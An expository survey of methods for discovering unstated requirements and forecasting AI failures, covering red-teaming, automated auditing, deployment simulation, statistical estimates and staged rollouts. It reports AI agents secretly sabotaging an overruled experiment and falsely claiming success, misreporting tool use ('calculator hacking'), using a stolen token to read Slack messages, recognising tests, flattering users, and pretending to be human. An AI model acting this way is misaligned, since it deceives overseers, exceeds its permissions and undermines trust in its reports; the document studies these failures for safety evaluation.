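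OpenAI then restricted the model to preset voices and added a classifier that cuts off any other voice. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's own tests, though OpenAI warned that it might end some conversations in languages other than English needlessly.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the general procedure. After a round of testing, staff work out which examples an existing policy covers. If none applies, they decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave, which reveals a requirement that had been implicit.

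### A public exercise at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise held in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a second model that screens out harmful requests and answers. The organisers first set the scope by writing a model card, a document that states what a model is for and how well it performs. They deliberately made its claims too ambitious, including that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model. Participants could win money by showing that the system didn't meet the card's claims.

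The organisers recruited from the conference crowd, and 495 people took part over two days. Participants received little direction, but in each report they had to address whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could make the model look worse by submitting only its failures.

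Participants submitted 200 reports to a panel drawn mainly from the institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes. The panel sent most of them back at the first stage, usually because they gave one example of a known kind of failure without showing it was systematic. Participants had no tool for labelling the model's answers, for example as safe or unsafe, so they had to explain their judgments in free text. McGregor and colleagues think a labelling tool would have been the most valuable addition.

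The panel also changed its rules partway through. On the first day it introduced a $50 prize for interesting single examples, alongside a $500 prize for systematic failures. Participants submitted a large number of ways around the safety filter, and by evening the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. It eventually awarded $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

One participant with a background in policy research noticed that the card's broad claims seemed to cover legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made things up. The panel then rewrote the card to exclude legal advice. The danger was realistic, because lawyers had already filed court documents citing cases that other chatbots had invented.

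The rule against legal advice looks like a revealed requirement, but it was only missing from one specification. The institute had already set it out in another document, which the participants hadn't seen. The panel had also assumed that any request WildGuard flagged would be refused, but while reading reports it learned that the organisers had chosen a more permissive setup, in which the software asked OLMo to refuse but didn't guarantee that it would.

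The vast majority of reports concerned the content filter, which already had rules. Even with an open invitation, most of the hackers did the kind of testing they knew best.

### Practice at Microsoft, and a critique

By October 2024 Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain that a red team can help define new harms, while benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, measure harms that people have already defined. The team starts with the harm a product could cause where customers will use it, then works backwards. The same model therefore needs different tests for helping with creative writing and for summarising patients' records.

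Microsoft's testers also play ordinary users who mean no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, and they complain that most safety research assumes an attacker. In one operation, testers posed as people in distress while talking to a chatbot, including someone who had lost a loved one. They did this while Microsoft was still working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling an acceptable reply from a risky one.

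The paper presents five case studies but doesn't report how many findings were new kinds of harm, so it is better evidence that red teams can find such harms than of how often they do.

Feffer and colleagues are more sceptical. They reviewed six red-teaming exercises, most run by AI companies, and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what red-teaming is for, who should do it, what access testers need or what to report. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two companies described testing that lasted six or seven months. Some testers who were short of time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce.

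All six exercises exposed problems, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues argue that treating red-teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater". The absence of withheld models is weaker evidence than it seems. Companies publish reports mainly about models they release, so a review of those reports might never include a withheld one. The survey of 104 papers by Feffer and colleagues is better evidence about the search for missing rules. Only two of the papers start without a defined risk, and one of those is by Casper and colleagues.

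### The problem of the judge

When testers look for behaviour that no rule covers, the judge has to recognise failures that nobody has listed. An automated judge with a fixed rubric can't do this alone. If it scores transcripts on ten qualities, two transcripts that match on all ten get the same score, however much they differ otherwise. A judge that used the instructions behind the false police tip as its rubric could have passed the tip, because none of the harms listed in those instructions clearly covered it.

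Casper and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to make GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, produce false statements. They trained a classifier on about 11,500 claims that other researchers had labelled true or false. Then they trained a program to write prompts that led GPT-3 to say things the classifier would call false. The program learned to write toxic nonsense, which the classifier reliably called false because it had no label for text that is neither true nor false.

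In a second version, the researchers read GPT-3's output before choosing the labels, and saw that they needed a third category, "neither". Contractors labelled 20,000 statements, 18% of which ended up in that category. With a classifier trained on these labels, the program began generating questions about American politics, and GPT-3's answers appeared to touch on common subjects of misinformation. People had to see the output to discover what the earlier classifier was missing. Their labels were not a perfect standard either, since the two people who labelled each statement agreed only 60.5% of the time.

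A rubric can have the same gap even when software drafts it from real cases. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a user checking criteria for medical cases. The list included blood loss but not the patient's age, which matters because losing blood is more dangerous for a child. The user added age only after reading some cases.

Developers can ask a modern language model whether anything in a transcript seems wrong, without limiting it to a rubric, and such a model might well have objected to the murder tip. But Bullwinkel and colleagues report that model judges work well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, and less reliably in specialised fields such as medicine.

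However good models get, they can suggest implicit requirements but not confirm them, because a requirement is implicit only if the people responsible would endorse it. People are imperfect judges too. Their criteria can drift, and one participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

### Automated auditing

Language models can now do much of the testing as well as the judging. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that works in three stages.

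1. A researcher describes a situation to explore in a short text called a seed.
2. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario, playing the user and inventing documents and tools. It talks to the model under test over many turns, and can go back and try another approach.
3. A judge model scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and flattery, and picks out the most worrying ones for people to read.

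Anthropic first tried Petri with 111 seeds on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seeds with two different auditors, producing 362 transcripts for each model, and three judges scored every transcript. Anthropic has also used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to search for serious failures. They thought of situations in which an agent could do damage, ran them and read the transcripts themselves. In one fictional scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment, and its manager has overruled the objection. In this role, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled the experiment, reported that it had completed successfully, and admitted the truth only when the manager asked direct questions.

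The researchers then ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models, and another model sorted the runs into categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 runs and openly in eight. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one run. The other ten models never interfered secretly, but many often did so openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs.

These numbers can't be used to rank the models. Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario by testing it on a few of them, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different version might have made other models fail. Also, 20 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

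The study mostly found new forms of failures that researchers already feared. Sabotage by agents, for example, was a known concern, but the way Gemini carried it out was new.

Another scenario comes closer to revealing a requirement that developers didn't know they held. The founder of a failing company wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 removed the payment from a company file at his request. In another, it sent details to a lawyer and warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues count both as failures, but a judge that checked only whether the agent helped with the fraud would have passed the second run. Even so, Anthropic had already described agents that report wrongdoing without permission, and had found in 2025 that they sometimes tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy.

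The four questions used to compare requirements techniques have different answers for each kind of testing.

| Method | What must people know in advance? | Who or what recognises the failure? | Which environment does it sample? | What does a discovery cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a known rule | The rule | A person or program that applies it | Inputs the testers think of, usually on a test version | Little for each attempt, once a program can do it |
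| Open-ended testing by people | Whom to recruit, and roughly what the system is for | The testers, then the people who write the rules | Situations the testers know or imagine | Up to months of experts' time, and sometimes distress from reading harmful material |
| Automated auditing | A situation worth exploring | A judge model, then people who read transcripts | One that a model simulates | Minutes of work for each idea, then computing and reading time |

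Nobody outside the test should come to harm, but the cybersecurity exercises of 2026 showed that a test can reach real systems by mistake.

### Objections and replies

Testers may share the developers' assumptions. Ahmad and colleagues note that OpenAI's staff generally draw up the first list of what to test, though outside experts can then add to it. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) argues that private red teams limit the public's say in what counts as safe enough, and responds with an open competition to test image generators. Recruiting more widely helps only if it brings in someone who would notice the problem, such as a wheelchair user testing a delivery robot.

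Red-team prompts also differ from ordinary use because testers are trying to cause failures, so their success rate is a poor guide to how often users will meet a problem. This hardly matters for finding a missing rule, since one example can be enough. The bigger problem is that testers who concentrate on attacks may neglect everyday requests, which is a good reason to have some of them act as ordinary users, as Microsoft has done.

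A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Anthropic tried to make Petri's scenarios more realistic by rewriting seeds and adding a classifier that rejects implausible moves by the auditor. Most models then showed fewer signs of recognising the test. But the new scenarios often hid the temptation among dull material, and some models never noticed it. A transcript without misbehaviour may therefore mean only that the model missed its chance to misbehave. Recognising a test can also cast doubt on a model's failures. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the model that most often remarked that it might be in a test.

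A test environment contains assumptions about deployment. When an auditor invents a company's email system, it also decides, without anyone noticing, what that system lacks. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that the behavior an auditor draws out of a model can depend on the context researchers give the auditor. Developers can replace some of the simulation with real software, and Anthropic says Petri can now run a model inside the software that surrounds it in actual use. This makes the agent's own equipment realistic, but other people and machines are still missing. A red team could have tested a single Waymo for months without hearing the honking, because it occurred only when many Waymos shared a parking lot.

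## Can failures in use be forecast before release?

A company with millions of users has records of what people ask for, so it needn't rely only on what testers think to try. Before it replaces one language model with another, it can give old requests to the new model and count the bad replies. The company can use this count to forecast how often failures will occur in ordinary use, which red-teaming predicts poorly, and can check the forecast after release.

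### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces a method called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe its five steps in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

1. Staff take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
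2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the company isn't yet tracking.
4. Staff add any important new kinds to their list and freeze the instructions that a grading model uses to recognise each kind. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, staff run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

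The simulation generates only the last reply, so it doesn't show what the user would have said next. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, including harassment, help with violent crime and lying about tools. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day. The team later corrected two errors that had both favoured its own method.

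### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, made up of real requests that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared it with Deployment Simulation on kinds of prohibited content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. It had recorded no failures of that kind for any model, so it couldn't predict a change.

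Deployment Simulation had more difficulty beating the simple assumption that every rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better overall on the team's main measure, which penalises a forecast for giving the real count a low probability. They were closer on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the other nine. The forecasts are still useful because developers most need warning of large changes, but developers don't know before release which behaviours will change.

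Some forecasts were almost exact and others were badly wrong, as these rates per 100,000 replies show.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

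According to OpenAI, the median forecast across the study was off by a factor of 1.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. In a post quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI blamed a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools, and said calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour in deployment.

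Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have revealed the behaviour before GPT-5.1's release, using only people's conversations with GPT-5. So conversations with an old model can reveal a behaviour that a new model introduces. The evidence is thin, however, because this was the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT over the period, and it was common enough to be fairly easy to find.

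Whether calculator hacking revealed a new requirement is also debatable. OpenAI surely already wanted its models not to mislead people about their tools, and "lying about tools" was a separate item on the list. The audit exposed a new way of breaking that rule and a gap in what the company was measuring.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people ask for different things after release, or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after GPT-5.4's release. They first had the model answer its own users' messages again in the simulation and compared its rate of misbehaviour with the rate in real use. Because the requests were the same, any difference came from the simulation. To measure the effect of changed requests, they then compared these simulated replies with GPT-5.4's simulated replies to GPT-5.2's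 users.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the simulation erred mainly because it generated replies with different software from the real product's, and has since fixed this.

This is encouraging for OpenAI's engineers, but it provides little evidence about new environments. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were used in the same product a few months apart, and the study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and other companies' applications built on the models. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method can handle a sudden change in a model's abilities.

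OpenAI has since used the method for other releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that prohibited content would stay at about the same level overall, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. When OpenAI checked the simulation by having GPT-5.5 answer its own users' messages again, the median error was a factor of 1.2. However, OpenAI couldn't fairly check its forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, as step five requires, because its improvements had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

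### Simulated tools

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which read or change something outside the conversation. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could cause the harm the company is trying to forecast, so OpenAI has another language model produce the tools' responses. That model can consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

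Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed a judge model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which staff replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with two models. A monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs for serious misalignment, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI defines "serious" as something a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, which is close to a definition of violating an implicit requirement. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took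 a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service, without the user's clear permission.

Deployment Simulation can therefore find this kind of failure in agents. OpenAI treats the figures mainly as a guide to risk inside the company, because outside customers use its agents differently.

### Test recognition

Replayed conversations give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than conventional tests do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It classed 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of records from each group of conventional tests. It seems to have recognized the conventional tests by their exam-style questions and similar formats. In 76% of tests designed to tempt it to cheat, GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how someone might be grading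 or monitoring it. It did so in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones.

The match was worse for agents. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, though the comparison isn't exact because the original runs came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this filter could only catch awareness that appeared in the written reasoning.

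### A version with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private records, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 by people who had free use of older ChatGPT models and agreed to share what they wrote. In the main study's comparison, forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

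The forecasts were surprisingly accurate for ones based on conversations two or three years out of date. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. WildChat contains mostly short chats, so the forecasts were least accurate where people's use of AI had probably changed most.

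Sheahan and Carroll also asked a model to judge replies from 15 models by four companies without a fixed list, flagging anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings were almost identical. Petri is meant to provoke serious failures, so the agreement could mean that everyday chats reveal a general tendency to misbehave. It could also mean that both rankings mostly reflect ordinary faults such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right.

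### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

Even a million replayed conversations are few compared with the billions that a popular model handles. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a failure that one prompt in 100 million is likely to cause. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, but ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred.

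Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, look for warnings in tests that the model appears to pass. A model that refuses a harmful query 9,999 times in 10,000 will almost certainly pass a single test, but it still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for each test query and use the highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set of queries.

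They first convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S be the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of S tends to follow a straight line:

log S = aψ + b

The numbers a and b come from fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so

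Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The developer puts in the number of queries expected after release and converts the resulting score back into a probability.

For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend holds, it shrinks by a third of its remaining size with each further tenfold increase in queries.

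| Share of queries | Failure probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |

In the test, almost no query failed more often than once in 10,000 tries. Among 100,000 queries, though, the developer should expect one that fails about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and on questions that gave a model the chance to seek power. When they used 900 misuse queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Their largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the tests, and the queries always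 came from the same source as the test queries. They say they did not study what happens when the kind of query changes.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that if real use includes a rare and risky kind of input that the test lacks, the line describes only the other inputs and the forecast comes out too low. Using WildChat prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. To fix this, they retrain the model so that its results on a small test predict its worst results on a large one. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold.

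*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses another method to estimate how often a model produces rare harmful replies. It samples from deliberately unsafe versions of the model, which produce such replies more often, and then corrects for the difference.

All of these methods need someone to name a behaviour before a program can measure its probability. Developers can use them to predict that a known failure will happen daily at scale, but not to discover a requirement that nobody has thought of.

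### How many kinds of failure remain unseen?

Developers can sometimes estimate how much they are missing without knowing what it is. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) recounts. Their estimate of the chance that the next item will be of a type not yet seen is

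number of types seen exactly once / number of items seen

Suppose a company has logged 300 incidents, including 18 types that it has seen exactly once. The chance that the next incident will be a new type is about 18/300, or 6%. This is because 18 of the 300 incidents have a type that appears nowhere else in the log, so each of those would have looked new if it had come last.

If the product has 100 incidents a day, the company should expect about six of them to be of types missing from its log. The estimate doesn't show whether those six belong to one type or several, or how serious they are. It also depends on how finely the company sorts its incidents. Calculator hacking, for instance, could be its own type or a case of lying about tools. If staff merged the 18 single cases into six broader types of three cases each, no type would have occurred exactly once and the estimate would fall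 to zero, even though the product hadn't changed.

Researchers have begun adapting the estimate to AI. The standard version assumes that developers fix the sample size in advance, but they may stop testing when the results look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a version that stays valid whenever they stop. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) counts situations that a system has met too few times to handle reliably, as well as those it has never met.

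### The rule of three

If a test finds no failures, there are no failure types to count, but a developer can still put an upper limit on the failure rate with the calculation used for robotaxi mileage, which statisticians call the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

If 200,000 replayed conversations contain no failure, the failure rate is probably below 1.5 per 100,000. A rate just under that would still mean almost 15,000 failures in a billion conversations.

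The rule assumes that the judge recognises every failure. If it recognises only a share s of them, the bound becomes

p < 3 / (s × n)

A judge that detects one failure in ten therefore makes the bound ten times weaker. If the judge's instructions don't count a behaviour as a failure, it detects none of those failures, so s is zero and the test sets no limit on how often the behaviour happens. This is usually the case with implicit requirements.

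Williams and colleagues set a more cautious limit for GPT-5.4. Their audit found no new kind of misalignment in about 700,000 real conversations. The rule of three would put the rate of any new kind below 0.0004%, but they claimed only that it was below about 0.003%, partly because they assumed that the audit might need ten examples of a kind to notice it. They also had to assume that the audit would never miss a kind with ten or more examples, and their only evidence that it could find new kinds was calculator hacking.

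### When the environment changes

All these calculations treat future cases as more draws from the same source. Suppose an assistant handles 300,000 test conversations without a failure, so that its failure rate is probably below 1 in 100,000. The company then lets it send emails, which it does in 2% of conversations, and one in 100 of those emails goes to somebody who shouldn't see it. The overall failure rate is now

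0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 20 in 100,000

This is 20 times the bound, although the arithmetic was correct. The 300,000 conversations contained no emails, so they provided no evidence about emails. A Good-Turing estimate from the old incident log would be just as uninformative. Similarly, the engineers could have replayed any number of Ariane 4's flights through the guidance software without producing an error, because they needed Ariane 5's trajectory to produce one.

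Using the latest conversations to forecast failures helps when change is gradual, since people's new habits soon appear in the records, but it doesn't help with an ability that no earlier model had. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited use by employees, the model failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

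The methods compare as follows on the four questions asked of requirements techniques and red-teaming.

| Method | What must people know in advance? | Who or what recognises the failure? | Which environment does it sample? | What does a discovery cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Simulation | Which behaviours to count; the audit needs only a general idea of misbehaviour | Grading and auditing models, then staff | Recent use of an earlier model, sometimes with simulated tools | Building the simulation, computing time and access to private conversations |
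| Extrapolation to rare behaviours | The behaviour, and a way to measure its probability | A program that scores each query | Test queries that should resemble real ones | Computing time, especially if each query needs many replies |
| Good-Turing and the rule of three | What counts as a failure, and how to sort failures into types | Whoever or whatever checked the cases | Wherever those cases came from | Almost nothing beyond collecting and checking the cases |

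Deployment Simulation can reveal a failure without exposing anyone to it, because no user receives the replayed replies. It does require people's conversations, which OpenAI took only from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying details automatically. An incident log takes little work to analyse, but each entry may record harm that has already happened. A company releasing its first product has neither past conversations nor a log, and can collect them only by letting some people use the product.

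## What does a staged rollout reveal, and at what cost?

A staged rollout gradually expands a system's users, locations or powers, with a decision at each stage to continue or stop. It tests the finished system in the real environment, where people do things that nobody predicted. Those people also bear the harm when the system fails, so the aim is to find failures while few people are exposed.

### Forms of staged release

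Companies often test a system on their own employees first. This internal pilot may have no formal rule for stopping, in which case it ends or changes when employees complain or when whoever oversees it sees something they dislike.

The next step may be a release to a small share of users, say 1%. Engineers watch for crashes, errors and complaints, and can set software to restore the old version if any of these passes a limit. An A/B test adds a comparison with randomly chosen users who keep the old version. The company chooses a metric it hopes to improve and several "guardrail" metrics, and stops the release if a guardrail clearly worsens. Guardrails protect only what the company has chosen to measure. Facebook used its "meaningful social interactions" metric as a guardrail, which limited efforts to repair the harm that the metric itself had caused.

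A company can also expand place by place, as robotaxi firms do. A crash, a regulator's order or local opposition may halt the expansion, although Waymo kept running in Austin when the school district asked it to pause during school hours. Or the company can loosen oversight in steps, so that people check less of the system's work as it proves reliable. The usual reasons to halt are then that reviewers disagree too much with the system's output or that a user is harmed.

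### GPT-4o and sycophancy

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

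Before release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for a while, but no test in the release process measured it.

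A few testers felt uneasy about an OpenAI update that had good figures, and the company had to decide whether to hold it back. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The release was gradual, but it finished about two days before the problem became clear. A stage can limit harm only if it lasts longer than people need to notice the failure. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

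An A/B test can miss such a problem because it usually compares averages. Suppose an update raises the share of approving ratings from 60% to 61% in 99% of conversations. In the other 1%, where people are asking for help in a crisis, approval falls from 60% to zero. The overall share is now

0.99 × 61% + 0.01 × 0% ≈ 60.4%

The average has improved even though every conversation about a crisis went badly. Flattery is even harder to detect from the average, because the person it harms may click thumbs-up.

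OpenAI also said that many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. A user's approval is a fairly good guide to whether a recipe or a piece of code was useful, but a poor guide to whether someone should have been encouraged to quit their job, since the person may not know for months. In its first account, OpenAI similarly said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

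OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so by the four-way test the model failed to meet a stated requirement. The missing rule was about the release process. OpenAI later committed to treating problems with, for example, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when nobody can measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests and planned to let interested users try some models before launch.

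### Project Vend

An internal pilot can expose missing requirements much more cheaply. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a payment tablet. Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, did the physical work. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products, keep its balance above zero, avoid ordering far more than it could store, and be concise.

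Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost. It offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers, and it did not act on an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. These failures mostly violated a stated requirement, since it had been instructed to make a profit. Other failures broke rules that nobody had written. For a time, Claudius told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It also promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody had written a rule against pretending to be human, because a human shopkeeper would not need one.

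Anthropic then gave Claudius newer models, better tools and shops in New York and London. Its follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), includes some clearer examples of missing requirements. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour Cash, a second agent acting as chief executive, were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. This was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Anthropic obviously wanted its shop to obey the law, but few people would think to mention the ban on onion futures when writing instructions for a vending machine.

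Some repairs worked well. Claudius now had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and could always see what it had paid for its stock. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The chief executive was less useful. Anthropic had hoped it would curb giveaways, and the number of discounts fell by about 80%. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole price of an item, so counting only discounts would have made the problem look nearly solved.

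The pilot cost little because Anthropic had limited what Claudius could do, such as by not letting it make purchases without a human. Its customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed tricking it, so they found loopholes quickly but were a poor guide to ordinary shoppers. After some months they lost interest, and Anthropic let reporters at The Wall Street Journal take over the testing. A pilot reveals less as its users get used to the system, even if many faults remain.

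### Prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults in Utah. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The company plans to reduce doctors' involvement in three stages, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

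| Stage | Patients | What doctors check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None reported |

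To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

If a failure affects a share p of patients, the chance of seeing it at least once among n patients is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If none of the first 100 patients experiences a particular kind of failure, Nolla could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that its rate is below about 3%. This rules out frequent failures of that kind, but a rarer failure could still harm many people at scale.

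| True failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 100 patients | Chance of seeing it in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

A failure that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear in either group. If Nolla later treated 20,000 people, the failure would affect about 20 of them.

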